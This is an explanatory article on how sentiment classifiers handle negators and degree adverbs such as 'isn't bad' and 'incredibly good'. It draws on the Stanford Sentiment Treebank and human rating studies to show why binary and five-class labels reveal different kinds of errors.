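# Negation and Degree Adverbs in Sentiment Classification: Why Models Fail on Phrases and Why Binary and Five-Class Labels Show Different Errors

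## Sentiment labels, modifiers and the models that read them

Sentiment classification is the automatic sorting of texts by the attitude they express, from negative to positive. Companies run it on product reviews and social media posts, and researchers have long used it to test how well a program handles meaning. Wiegand, Balahur and colleagues point out in *A Survey on the Role of Negation in Sentiment Analysis* (2010) that a review may hold twenty opinions of which only one or two contain a negation, so a program can misread those and still label the review correctly. A two-word phrase contains no other opinions to make up for a misread negation.

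To classify "isn't bad" correctly, a classifier has to apply "isn't" to "bad" and then determine whether the phrase becomes positive or only neutral. In "incredibly good", the word "good" already makes the phrase positive, so the classifier only has to rate it higher than "good" alone. A classifier that ignored "incredibly" would still label the phrase correctly if the only labels were positive and negative.

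### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes a text and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Binary labels are negative and positive; five-class labels are very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. Most neural classifiers first turn the text into a vector $x$ (a list of numbers) and multiply it by a matrix with one row per label, which yields one number $z_k$ for each label $k$. A function called softmax then converts these numbers into probabilities:

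$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the label with the largest $p_k$. Since the probabilities add up to one, a binary classifier can represent "isn't bad" as neutral only by giving both labels equal probability.

A sentiment score is a single number, usually from -1 (most negative) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (most positive), so it is finer than a label. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, turned five class probabilities back into a score by multiplying each probability by the midpoint of its class on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and adding the results. A phrase with half its probability on very negative and half on negative scores 0.2, which is -0.6 on the scale from -1 to 1.

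### Negators and degree adverbs

Zhu and colleagues define a negator as a word or word group that negates what it modifies, such as "not", "never" or "isn't". Its argument is the text it applies to. In "isn't very good", the negator is "isn't" and the argument is "very good".

Scope is the part of a sentence whose meaning the negator affects. In a short phrase it coincides with the negator's argument, but in a full sentence a person or program has to work out where it ends. Wiegand and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who does not like the design of a phone but finds some of its functions intriguing. The scope of "not" includes "like" but ends with the clause, so "intriguing" stays positive. When all the sentiment-bearing words lie outside the scope, as in "The film, which I had not heard of, is great", the negation is irrelevant and should be ignored. Some uses of "not" negate nothing,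 as in "Not only is this phone expensive".

Degree adverbs change the strength of what they modify, meaning its distance from neutral. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, include "very", "fairly", "quite" and "less" among them. Amplifiers such as "extremely" increase strength and downtoners such as "fairly" reduce it, so an amplifier should move "good" up the sentiment scale and "bad" down it.

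Some amplifiers complicate classification because they look positive or negative on their own. "Incredibly" sounds like praise and "terribly" like a complaint, but "incredibly boring" is an insult and "terribly funny" is a compliment. *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (2019) includes the sentence "It's an awfully derivative story" in its error collection. "Awfully" looks negative there, as does the word it modifies, but a classifier that counted "awfully" as a negative word would go wrong on "awfully good".

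### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Much of the research on these phrases relies on one dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), in which phrases inside a sentence have their own human sentiment ratings. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues introduced it in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). They started with 10,662 snippets of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected from the website Rotten Tomatoes. The snippets' existing labels came from the reviewer's verdict on the film, which does not always match the text. One snippet labeled positive begins "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying", but the reviewer had given the film three stars out of five. Socher and colleagues therefore asked readers to rate the text itself.

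The Stanford Parser, a program that analyses grammar, first processed the snippets. After some cleaning, this produced 11,855 sentences, each with a binary tree, a diagram that joins words into phrases, two pieces at a time, until one node covers the whole sentence. The trees contain 215,154 different phrases, counting single words and whole sentences. Three judges rated each phrase through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw ten phrases at a time, drawn at random and without context. A sample screen includes "investigate", "50s", "No worse" and "I simply can't recommend it enough", which is high praise despite its negator.

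The judges answered by moving a slider with seven marks, from "very negative" to "very positive", and three stops between neighbouring marks, which makes 25 positions. The published score is the average of the three ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For instance, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for sst* lists "still charming" at 0.736. Three ratings that sum to 56 give this score if position 1 counts as 0 and position 25 as 1.

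The five-class form, SST-5, divides that scale into five equal parts. In the lecture slides *Supervised sentiment analysis*, Potts, one of SST's creators, gives the number of training sentences in each class.

| SST-5 class | Score (0 to 1) | Score (-1 to 1) | Training sentences | Label in SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very negative | 0 to 0.2 | -1 to -0.6 | 1,092 | negative |
| negative | 0.2 to 0.4 | -0.6 to -0.2 | 2,218 | negative |
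| neutral | 0.4 to 0.6 | -0.2 to 0.2 | 1,624 | none (removed) |
| positive | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 2,322 | positive |
| very positive | 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 1,288 | positive |

The class names are one step stronger than the labels on the slider. "Positive" is at position 21 on the slider, or 0.83, so a phrase that all three judges marked "positive" falls in the very positive class. "Somewhat positive", at 0.67, falls in the positive class. Socher and colleagues merged the two strongest marks on each side because judges rarely used the extremes. The boundary between the positive and very positive classes therefore roughly separates phrases that judges thought somewhat positive from those they thought plainly positive, which is a finer distinction than the class names suggest.

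The ratings are also noisy. Socher and colleagues report an average variance of 9.7 on the 25-point scale. If that is the variance among judges of the same phrase, as it appears to be, a typical rating is about three positions from the mean, and a class is only about five positions wide. In the tree for "Yet the act is still charming here.", for example, the phrase "is still charming here" is labelled very positive, but the same phrase with the full stop attached is labelled only positive. Rating phrases out of context also affects the labels of degree adverbs. In a sample tree for a sentence about a film that is dark but "surprisingly funny", the judges labelled "surprisingly" by itself as positive.

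SST-2, the binary form, merges the two negative classes and the two positive ones, and drops the neutral sentences, which make up about 20% of the data. The training set shrinks from 8,544 sentences to 6,920, the development set (for tuning a model) from 1,101 to 872, and the test set from 2,210 to 1,821. Other researchers have made binary versions differently. *SentiWords* (2015) discarded every sentence scored between -0.5 and 0.5, which left 5,365 sentences, most of them presumably easy. The Hugging Face dataset card mentions rounding each score to 0 or 1, which keeps the neutral sentences and labels each one positive or negative.

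In the usual set-up that Potts describes, a model may train on phrases from inside the sentences but is tested only on full sentences. An ordinary SST test score therefore measures how well the model handles "isn't bad" only indirectly, through longer sentences that contain similar phrases.

### Five kinds of model

**Bag of words.** The oldest models in common use count which words occur in a text and discard their order. "Not good, just bad" and "not bad, just good" are the same input to them. The usual classifier on top is linear: every word has a fixed weight, the weights add up along with a constant $b$, and the sign of the total decides the label. Such a classifier cannot treat "not" as a reversal. To label "good" and "not bad" positive and "bad" and "not good" negative, it would need

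$$b + w_{good} > 0, \qquad b + w_{not} + w_{bad} > 0,$$
$$b + w_{bad} < 0, \qquad b + w_{not} + w_{good} < 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that $2b + w_{not} + w_{good} + w_{bad}$ is positive. Adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is negative, so no choice of weights satisfies all four inequalities.

The standard fix for negation is to change the words that the model counts. Wiegand and colleagues describe a 2002 system by Pang and others that added the prefix NOT to every word between a negator and the next punctuation mark, so that "good" and "NOT good" could have separate weights. The gain was negligible because the rule marks many words that have no sentiment to reverse, and most marked words are too rare to learn from. Counting pairs of neighbouring words helps when a pair such as "not appealing" is frequent in the training data, but it doesn't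 help when the negator is further from the word it negates.

**Recursive networks.** Every word has a vector, and a recursive neural network follows the parse tree, using one function $g$ to compute each phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts. For "not very good", with word vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, it computes $p_1 = g(b, c)$ for "very good" and then $p_2 = g(a, p_1)$ for the whole phrase. A softmax classifier can predict a label at every node. In an example from Socher and colleagues, "not" and "very" are neutral, "good" is positive, "very good" is very positive and "not very good" is negative.

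In the simplest version, $g$ stacks the two vectors, multiplies them by a matrix $W$ and squashes the result with the tanh function. The recursive neural tensor network (RNTN), the model that Socher and colleagues proposed, adds a term that multiplies the entries of the two vectors with each other:

$$p_1 = \tanh\left(\begin{bmatrix} b \\ c \end{bmatrix}^{T} V \begin{bmatrix} b \\ c \end{bmatrix} + W \begin{bmatrix} b \\ c \end{bmatrix}\right)$$

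Here $V$ is a tensor, a stack of matrices with one for each entry of the output. Multiplication, which the linear classifier lacked, lets the effect of "not" depend directly on the vector beside it. The tree and the separate weights for left and right parts capture word order. The tree also gives a candidate scope for each negator, provided the parser got the sentence right.

The RNTN can still misjudge the strength of a phrase. In one tree that Socher and colleagues print, it labels "incredibly" positive, "dull" very negative and "incredibly dull" only negative. The polarity is correct, but the phrase is rated milder than "dull" alone, even though "incredibly" is an amplifier.

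A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running vector as its memory. At each word, learned gates (numbers between 0 and 1) determine how much of the old memory to keep and how much new material to add. Word order matters because each update starts from the memory of earlier words. The network has no parse tree, so in "not very good" it has to keep "not" in memory until it reads "good", and it has to learn from examples how far a negator's scope extends. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) adds a second pass from right to left. The version in *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* joins the final states of the two passes and feeds them to a softmax layer.

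**Fine-tuned BERT-type models.** BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer, a network that updates each word's vector in every layer with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words in the text. The vector for "good" can therefore draw directly on the vector for "not", however far apart the two words are. The mixing ignores word order, so BERT adds a position vector to each word's vector at the input. Its developers first trained it on a large body of ordinary text to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples such as those in SST. Before fine-tuning starts, the network has already processed "not" in a great many contexts.

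**Prompted large language models** are much larger transformers whose basic training is predicting the next word. A user describes the task in plain language and the model writes its answer, often without any labelled examples. A program with access to the next-word probabilities can compare those of the label words, which makes the model a classifier in the strict sense. These models also use word order, but most process text only from left to right, so the vector for "good" can depend on an earlier "not" but not on a later one. SST-5 poses a particular difficulty for them because a prompt that lists only the five class names omits the cut-offs, including the fact that very positive begins at 0.8 and that a slider mark labelled "positive" falls above it.

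### Compositionality

Every model on this list except the plain bag of words has access to word order, but it may or may not use that order to build the sentiment of a phrase from its parts. The principle of compositionality holds that the meanings of a phrase's parts, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities* (2018) credits this principle to Richard Montague. Moilanen and Pulman (2007) applied it to sentiment in *Sentiment composition*, reasoning that if the meaning of a sentence depends in this way on the meanings of its parts, then its polarity is "a function of the polarities of its parts" (quoted in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, 2023).

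The polarity of a phrase depends on more than the polarities of its parts. "Not" and "very" are both neutral in the example tree, yet "not good" is negative and "very good" is very positive. The function that combines the parts must also account for what each modifier does. Moilanen and Pulman call sentiment quasi-compositional, and their system has operations for reversing a polarity and for resolving conflicts between parts with different polarities. *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities* found that, for most phrases containing both a positive and a negative word, the words' polarities and parts of speech were not enough to predict the phrase's sentiment reliably. Rules that work from the words alone also fail on sarcasm, as in the complaint "I love it when people yell at me first thing in the morning."

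Compositionality is a harder standard for a model to meet than accuracy. "Isn't bad" is a common phrase, so a network could memorize its score and get it right every time without combining the two words. Better evidence would come from pairing "isn't" with a word that never appeared next to it in training, because the network would have to compute the score from the parts.

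## How people rate negated and intensified phrases

Showing that a classifier misjudges "isn't bad" requires knowing how people judge it. For years, programs used simple rules for how a negator changes a sentiment score. Two studies from the National Research Council Canada later compared such rules with human ratings of thousands of phrases, and neither of the two standard rules fits the ratings well.

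### Two rules for negation

Both rules take the score of the argument, $s$, and return a score for the negated phrase. The reversing rule flips the sign:

$$f(s) = -s$$

Wiegand and colleagues trace this rule to a 2004 proposal by Livia Polanyi and Annie Zaenen, in which "clever" scores 2 and "not clever" scores -2. Polanyi and Zaenen never built their model, but other researchers soon tested a nearly identical one on whole reviews and found that it helped.

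The shifting rule moves the score a fixed distance $C$ towards the other side of the scale:

$$f(s) = s - \text{sign}(s) \cdot C$$

*Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) uses it in SO-CAL, a program that scores reviews by looking up their words in hand-made dictionaries. The dictionary scores run from -5 to 5, and $C$ is 4, or 0.8 on the scale from -1 to 1. The table converts some of these scores to that scale and applies both rules.

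| Argument | Score | Reversing | Shifting, C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 1.0 | -1.0 | 0.2 |
| good | 0.6 | -0.6 | -0.2 |
| acceptable | 0.2 | -0.2 | -0.6 |
| bad | -0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| terrible | -1.0 | 1.0 | -0.2 |

The two rules give the same score only when the argument's score is exactly half of $C$. They also rank phrases differently. Reversing gives "not excellent" the lowest score in the table, equal to that of "atrocious". Taboada and colleagues thought this plainly wrong, since "not excellent" seems milder than "not good", and shifting gives the order they wanted. But shifting has an odd effect on arguments weaker than 0.4, which it moves further from neutral, so "not acceptable" scores three times as far from neutral as "acceptable".

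SO-CAL multiplies a word's score $s$ by $1+p$, where $p$ is a percentage assigned to the degree adverb that modifies it. The percentage is -50% for "slightly", -30% for "somewhat", +25% for "very" and +50% for "extraordinarily". An amplifier therefore adds more to a strong word than to a weak one, which Taboada and colleagues justify by comparing "truly fantastic" with "truly okay". Multiplication can also push a score above the scale's maximum of 5, as with "most excellent", which scores 10.

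The phrase "not very good" combines negation with an intensifier. If "very" raises "good" from 0.6 to 0.75, reversing the sign gives "not very good" a score of -0.75, below "not good" at -0.6. Shifting the score down by 0.8 instead gives it -0.05, above "not good" at -0.2. Taboada and colleagues considered the reversal result a flaw and suggested that fine-tuning could fix the shifting rule's remaining problems. They had no ratings of the phrases to check either result against.

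### What best-worst scaling shows

Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected scores for 3,207 terms. About half (1,621) are common positive and negative words from a study of word meaning by the psychologist Charles Osgood. The other 1,586 are frequent phrases that combine those words with one or more of 64 modifiers: negators, degree adverbs and modal verbs such as "might".

The judges did not place terms on a scale. They saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative, a method that researchers call best-worst scaling. The two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving open only the order of the middle two. Each term appeared in eight sets of four and ten people judged each set, so a term's score rests on about 80 judgments:

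$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{\text{times picked as most positive} - \text{times picked as most negative}}{\text{times shown}}$$

A term that judges picked as most positive 60 times out of 80, and as most negative 4 times, would score 0.7. A score of 0 means judges picked the term as most positive and most negative equally often. This puts it in the middle of this particular list, but judges may not have thought it neutral. The scores are very stable. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad split the ten answers for each set in half and ranked the terms separately from each half, the two rankings correlated at 0.98.

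To decide which changes in score matter, the researchers used the least perceptible difference, a concept from psychophysics. They grouped pairs of terms by the difference in their scores and counted how often the judges' picks put the higher-scoring term above the other. This happens about half the time when the scores are nearly equal, and more often as the difference grows. The least perceptible difference is the point beyond which this share stays above 50% with 99.9% confidence, and it was 0.069. This threshold describes the judges as a group. At that difference, the average judge is only slightly more likely than chance to order two terms correctly. The threshold also depends partly on the amount of data, because more judgments would narrow the confidence interval and lower the threshold.

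For the main comparison, Kiritchenko and Mohammad kept only words with scores of at least 0.3 or at most -0.3, and subtracted each word's score from the score of the phrase that contains it.

| Modifier | Word it modifies | Pairs | Average change | Rose by 0.069 or more | Fell by 0.069 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| negator | positive | 265 | -0.926 | 1 | 264 |
| negator | negative | 71 | +0.791 | 71 | 0 |
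| modal verb | positive | 258 | -0.317 | 9 | 231 |
| modal verb | negative | 72 | +0.238 | 54 | 8 |
| degree adverb | positive | 435 | 0.201 (absolute) | 106 | 212 |
| degree adverb | negative | 163 | 0.166 (absolute) | 42 | 68 |

Negators almost always move a word's score in the expected direction, and the average change is more than ten times the least perceptible difference. Strong words move further than weak ones, so shifting every score by a single constant $C$ is wrong, but they move much less than reversing the score predicts. For instance, "did not harm" scores only 0.194. Words with nearly equal scores can also end up with very different scores after the same negator, so no formula that uses only the word's original score could fit the data closely.

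On average, "not very" lowers a positive word's rating by 0.961 and "not" by 0.959. These averages cover different words (14 for "not very" and 45 for "not"), but they don't support either rule's prediction that adding "very" to a negated phrase, as in "not very good", makes a clear difference.

Other negators differ more. "Will not be" lowers the scores of positive words by an average of 1.066, and "never" by only 0.650, a contrast that Kiritchenko and Mohammad highlight in their introduction. But the figure for "never" is an average over only seven phrases, including the idiom "never better", which people rate above "better". Without that phrase, the average drop for "never" would be about 0.79, close to those for "nothing" and "may not". The averages for negative words also come from few phrases, between 5 and 14 for each negator.

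Degree adverbs shift sentiment ratings much less than negators do. Their average shifts are only two or three times the least perceptible difference, even though these are averages of absolute values, so rises and falls don't cancel out. Kiritchenko and Mohammad report that the shift falls below that difference in 35% of phrases with positive words and 37% of those with negative words, but their table implies lower shares: 117 of 435 phrases (27%) and 53 of 163 (33%). They don't explain the discrepancy. On either count, judges could barely tell at least a quarter of these phrases from the bare word, and for those phrases a classifier that ignores the adverb makes no error that a reader would notice.

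Adverbs do not always strengthen or weaken words as expected. "Highly" was the only amplifier that consistently and significantly raised the ratings of positive words. "Extremely" and "very very" made negative words significantly more negative. "Certainly" raised the rating of "important" by about 0.21 but lowered that of "hope" by about 0.31, so no fixed percentage can reproduce its effect on both words. "Fairly", "relatively", "probably" and "too" consistently weakened positive words.

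Grammar books class "less" as a degree adverb, but unlike the others, it changes the ratings of positive words by 0.835, about as much as a negator does. A program that treats "less" as a mild downtoner like "fairly" would get the polarity of many phrases wrong.

An adverb can lose much of the meaning of its base word. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compares how people and language models rate words for sensory strength, not sentiment. People rated "toughly" low for every sense, including touch, even though "tough" had a touch rating of about 3. The models rated "toughly" high for touch and, when asked follow-up questions, referred to the texture of tough things. If models did the same with sentiment, they would carry some of the negative meaning of "terrible" into "terribly funny". The sensory ratings make this worth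 testing, but they can't show that it happens.

### Negators in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Zhu and colleagues tested the negation rules on SST, where a negator can apply to anything from one word to a long clause. They searched the trees for "not", "no", "never" and combinations such as "didn't", and paired each one with the phrase the tree joins it to. This gave 2,261 pairs, 1,845 for training and 416 for testing. Each model predicted the human rating of the negated phrase, and the researchers measured its mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and rating.

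The simplest models applied a rule to the argument's human score. Zhu and colleagues fitted $C$ to the training pairs, whereas earlier researchers had chosen it by intuition. They also tried versions with a separate $C$ for each negator, for positive and negative arguments, and for each combination of negator and polarity. They then trained the RNTN, the recursive network of Socher and colleagues, and a variant that also takes the argument's human rating as input. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, so the last column shows the errors doubled to match the scale from -1 to 1.

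| Model | Error (0 to 1) | Error (-1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| random guess | 0.2796 | 0.559 |
| reversing | 0.1480 | 0.296 |
| shifting, one constant | 0.1452 | 0.290 |
| shifting, by argument polarity | 0.1417 | 0.283 |
| shifting, by negator | 0.1415 | 0.283 |
| shifting, by negator and polarity | 0.1387 | 0.277 |
| the same, plus memorized phrases | 0.1222 | 0.244 |
| RNTN | 0.1097 | 0.219 |
| RNTN plus the argument's rating | 0.1062 | 0.212 |

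Both classic rules roughly halve the error of random guessing, which is a weak baseline. A rule that gives every negated phrase the same mildly negative score would be a stronger one, but Zhu and colleagues don't report it. Adding constants to the rules gives a small but significant improvement. The large improvement comes from models that use the words of the argument, and the plain RNTN achieves it without the human rating that the rules receive.

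Some of that improvement could come from memorization. If the same negator and argument occur in both training and test data, a program can look up the score. Adding such a lookup to the best shifting rule cut its error by 0.0165, which is 57% of the gap between that rule's error and the RNTN's. Since SST stores one score per distinct phrase, the lookup should be almost exactly right whenever it applies. If the repeated phrases were about as hard for the rule as the others, roughly one test pair in eight had a match in the training data. The RNTN still has a lower error than the rule with the lookup, so it must generalize to some extent beyond phrases it has seen. The average error doesn't show how much of this generalization comes from combining a negator with its argument.

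Even a perfect model would have some error, because the SST ratings are noisy. Given the variance that Socher and colleagues report, chance alone moves a score by about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale if the judges' errors are independent. That is over half of the RNTN's error, and ratings of negated phrases may well be noisier than average.

The RNTN's errors grow steadily with the depth of the phrase in the tree, meaning the number of levels from the negated phrase down to its furthest word. Up to a depth of four, the human rating of the argument did not help the network further, which suggests that it already judged short arguments adequately. Phrases like "isn't bad" are therefore among the easiest in this dataset for a recursive network.

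Zhu and colleagues recommend modelling every negator separately, because some differ significantly in how far they shift their arguments. But negators rank differently in SST than in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's list. "Is never" is one of the strongest negators in SST, with an average shift of 0.26 (0.52 after doubling), while "never" has the smallest effect on positive words in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's list. "Does not" outranks "cannot" in SST, but their order is reversed for positive words in the list. So at least part of a negator's apparent strength probably comes from the arguments that follow it.

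They also measured 319 downtoners and similar words and found that three of them ("barely", "unlikely" and "superficial") shift sentiment about as much as negators do. Together with the result for "less", this suggests that negators and downtoners differ more in grammar than in their effect on sentiment.

### Why "not terrible" is not "good"

The reversing rule confuses two kinds of opposites, which Israel (2004) distinguishes in *The Pragmatics of Polarity*. Exactly one of two contradictories must be true, whereas contraries cannot both be true but can both be false. "Sally smiled" and "Sally didn't smile" are contradictories, while "Sally smiled" and "Sally frowned" are contraries, because she may have done neither. "Good" and "bad" are also contraries, with a wide middle ground. Taken literally, "not bad" covers everything from mediocre upwards, and "not terrible" also includes what is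 merely bad.

A negated phrase can imply more than it states, because denying a strong claim tends to suggest that a weaker one holds. In Israel's example, someone who says that Hank can't run a five-minute mile suggests that he can run a slower one. Evaluative words form similar scales, with "terrible", "bad" and "mediocre" on the negative side and "excellent", "good" and "OK" on the positive side. A critic who calls a film "not terrible" therefore suggests that a milder negative word applies. Taboada and colleagues make a similar point about positive words, observing that it is hard to say "not spectacular" without implying that the film has some merit.

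People interpret negated praise and negated criticism differently. "He's not nice" usually means that he is mean, but "he's not mean" does not mean that he is nice. Israel, following the linguist Laurence Horn, explains that criticism is awkward, so speakers express it as a negated compliment, and listeners, who know the habit, read the phrase as stronger than its literal meaning. Speakers can praise someone directly, so one who says "not mean" must have had a reason to avoid "nice". Word formation follows the same pattern, since English has "unhappy", "unkind" and "unwise" but no "unsad", "uncruel" or "unfoolish". This strengthening happens only with mildly positive words, so "she's not ecstatic" doesn't mean that she is miserable.

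Another reason is that people mostly use negation to deny what somebody might have believed. To adapt an example that Israel cites, it would be odd to open a conversation by announcing that one's wife is not pregnant. Someone who calls a thing "not terrible" therefore brings up the possibility that it was terrible, even while rejecting it. Potts (2015), in *On the negativity of negation*, describes negation in natural language as "persistently negative in the pragmatic sense", and adds that certain accompanying expressions modulate the effect. Israel's examples of such expressions include "at all", which makes a denial more emphatic, and "all that", which softens it, as in "isn't all that interested".

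If negation is itself slightly negative, negating a positive word should move its score further than negating a negative one. The average shifts fit this prediction, at 0.926 for positive words and 0.791 for negative words. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't match the two groups for strength, and stronger words move further whatever their polarity. The failure of the reversing rule at the ends of the scale is stronger evidence for the account, because the middle ground between contraries is widest there.

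Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, tracked how people form these judgments. Seventy-eight participants read phrases such as "not good" or "really not quiet" one word at a time and moved a cursor to a point on a scale between the adjective and its opposite. For negated phrases, the cursor first moved towards the bare adjective's side, around half a second after the adjective appeared, then turned towards the other side from about 0.7 seconds. It ended nearer the middle than for phrases without "not", so "not bad" did not reach the position of "good". Participants also responded to negated phrases more slowly and with more variation.

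The participants received feedback on their answers, which might have taught them where to stop, so Zuanazzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 55 new people and no feedback. The endpoints showed the same pattern. Only some of the six adjective pairs express an evaluation (the others include "hot" and "cold"), so the finding concerns negated adjectives in general. This makes it harder to attribute the result to politeness alone, since people have little reason to soften a word like "cold".

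### Why the two rating studies differ in size

Both Canadian studies found that the two rules fit poorly, but their estimates of how much a negator changes sentiment differ. On the scale from -1 to 1, Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that negation changed scores by an average of 0.93 for positive words and 0.79 for negative ones. In SST, even a strong negator such as "is never" shifts its argument by only 0.52.

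One likely reason is that the studies included different words. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left out terms scored between -0.3 and 0.3 because near-neutral terms tend to change little under these modifiers. Zhu and colleagues kept all arguments, including the many in film reviews that have little sentiment to reverse, which lowers the average change.

The method of rating may also matter. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had twenty people rate each of the same 3,207 terms again on a nine-point scale. The new scores correlate with the best-worst scores at 0.93 overall, but at -0.05 for the 83 positive phrases that contain a negator, such as "not hurt" and "nothing wrong". When the ratings of those phrases are split in half, scores from the two halves correlate at 0.17 for the nine-point scale, against 0.79 for best-worst scaling. The nine-point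 scale's low reliability is partly due to the phrases having similar scores, which makes any ranking fragile, but best-worst scaling was much more reliable on the same phrases.

That is a problem for SST, which uses a slider and only three ratings per phrase. On the nine-point scale, ratings of these 83 phrases have a standard deviation of 1.17 points. An average of three such ratings would have a standard error of about 0.17 on the scale from -1 to 1, enough to move a phrase across the boundary between neutral and positive. A classifier may be marked wrong on "not bad" because the three people who rated it happened to rate it close to neutral.

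The smaller shifts in SST could come from a systematic compression of scores, but not from random error of this kind, which raises scores as often as it lowers them. Judges on SST rarely moved the slider to its extremes, whereas best-worst scaling requires judges to pick a best and a worst term every time, which spreads the scores out. The experiment with both methods gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Scores from the two methods differ by 0.08 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.16 after doubling. For the method alone to change a typical shift by 0.3, it would have to push most words one way and their negated phrases the other. The gap for positive words is at least 0.4, so the method is unlikely to account for all of it.

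The third possible explanation is the length of the arguments. The phrases in the first study are short and common, whereas a negator in SST may attach to a clause that mixes praise, complaint and plot summary, and readers may take it to deny only one of these. The RNTN's errors grow with depth, which shows that long arguments are harder to predict, but not that people's ratings shift less when long arguments are negated.

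Of the three explanations, the choice of words has the most direct support, because strong words shift more than weak ones within a single study using a single method. Computing the average shift in SST for one-word arguments that score beyond 0.3 on either side could settle much of the question without new ratings. An average close to 0.9 would mean that the choice of words and the length of the arguments explain the gap, while one near 0.5 would make the slider the most likely explanation.

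## Why binary and five-class labels expose different errors

Human ratings show how far a modifier should move the score of a phrase. If a classifier misjudges that shift, it makes a labeling error only if the predicted score and the true score fall on different sides of a class boundary. On the scale from -1 to 1, binary labels have one boundary at 0, while the five classes of SST-5 have boundaries at -0.6, -0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

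### How often a missed modifier crosses a boundary

Suppose a classifier ignores a modifier and so misses the true score of a phrase by a distance $d$. Each SST-5 class is 0.4 wide. If true scores spread evenly across a class, the share of predictions that land in another class is

$$P(\text{five-class error}) = \frac{d}{0.4} \quad \text{for } d \le 0.4$$

A degree adverb changes the score of a positive word by about 0.2 on average, which is half the width of a class. A classifier that ignores the adverb would therefore get the five-class label wrong about half the time. The true rate is somewhat lower because the outermost classes have a boundary on only one side. If "excellent" is already very positive, a classifier that ignores "truly" in "truly excellent" still gives the correct label.

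The same shift of 0.2 changes the sign of a score only when the true score is within 0.2 of 0. That range is the neutral class, which SST-2 leaves out. A classifier with otherwise accurate scores could therefore ignore every adverb with an effect below 0.2 and make no binary errors.

Negators move scores by 0.8 to 0.9 on average, or at least two class widths, so ignoring one almost always changes the five-class label and usually changes the binary label too. The main exceptions for the binary label are phrases such as "not terrible", which can still score below 0.

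Five-class labels also pick up differences that hardly matter to readers. The least perceptible difference in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings, 0.069, changes the label about 17% of the time.

Most real classifiers pick a class by comparing class probabilities rather than by cutting a score at fixed points, so these figures show which errors the labels can reveal but don't predict any particular model's error rate.

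### "Never good", "never easy" and "never better"

Three words from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's list show how binary and five-class labels expose different errors. "Good" (0.556), "easy" (0.598) and "better" (0.486) have similar scores on their own but very different scores after "never" is added. The table compares the human ratings with the predictions of two hypothetical models, one that ignores "never" and one that reverses the sign of the word's score.

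| Phrase | Human rating | Model that ignores "never" | Model that reverses the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| never good | -0.542 (negative) | 0.556 (positive) | -0.556 (negative) |
| never easy | -0.112 (neutral) | 0.598 (positive) | -0.598 (negative) |
| never better | 0.666 (very positive) | 0.486 (positive) | -0.486 (negative) |

With a single boundary at 0, the model that ignores "never" makes two errors, on "never good" and "never easy". With five classes it gets all three phrases wrong. The sign-reversing model makes one binary error, on "never better", and two five-class errors.

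SST-2 would leave out "never easy" because it is neutral. Each model would then get one of the two remaining phrases wrong, so their binary accuracy would be equal even though "never" has no effect on one model's predictions and too large an effect on the other's.

Placing these ratings in SST's classes is only illustrative. The scores come from best-worst scaling, while SST's class boundaries apply to slider ratings, so SST's judges might not call "never easy" neutral, despite its score of -0.112. "Never better" is also an idiom, so it is unusually hard for any rule to handle.

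### Polarity, neutral and strength errors

Five-class errors fall into three kinds. A polarity error labels a positive text negative or a negative text positive. A strength error gets the polarity right but the strength wrong. A neutral error labels a neutral text positive or negative, or labels a positive or negative text neutral.

| Correct label | Predicted very negative | Predicted negative | Predicted neutral | Predicted positive | Predicted very positive |
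|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very negative | correct | strength | neutral | polarity | polarity |
| negative | strength | correct | neutral | polarity | polarity |
| neutral | neutral | neutral | correct | neutral | neutral |
| positive | polarity | polarity | neutral | correct | strength |
| very positive | polarity | polarity | neutral | strength | correct |

The model that ignores "never" makes a polarity error on "never good", a neutral error on "never easy" and a strength error on "never better". Binary labels can show polarity errors but not strength errors. They also don't show how the model classifies neutral texts.

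Ignoring "incredibly" in "incredibly good" usually causes a strength error, though it can cause a neutral error when the phrase scores only just above 0.2. Ignoring "isn't" in "isn't good" usually causes a polarity error. If judges rate "isn't bad" neutral, a model that ignores "isn't" and calls the phrase negative makes a neutral error, and so does a model that reverses "bad" and calls it positive. An error count therefore has to record the direction of each neutral error, or it will combine two opposite mistakes about the negator. It also has to record the direction of strength errors, because ignoring "extremely" makes a prediction too weak and ignoring "fairly" makes it too strong.

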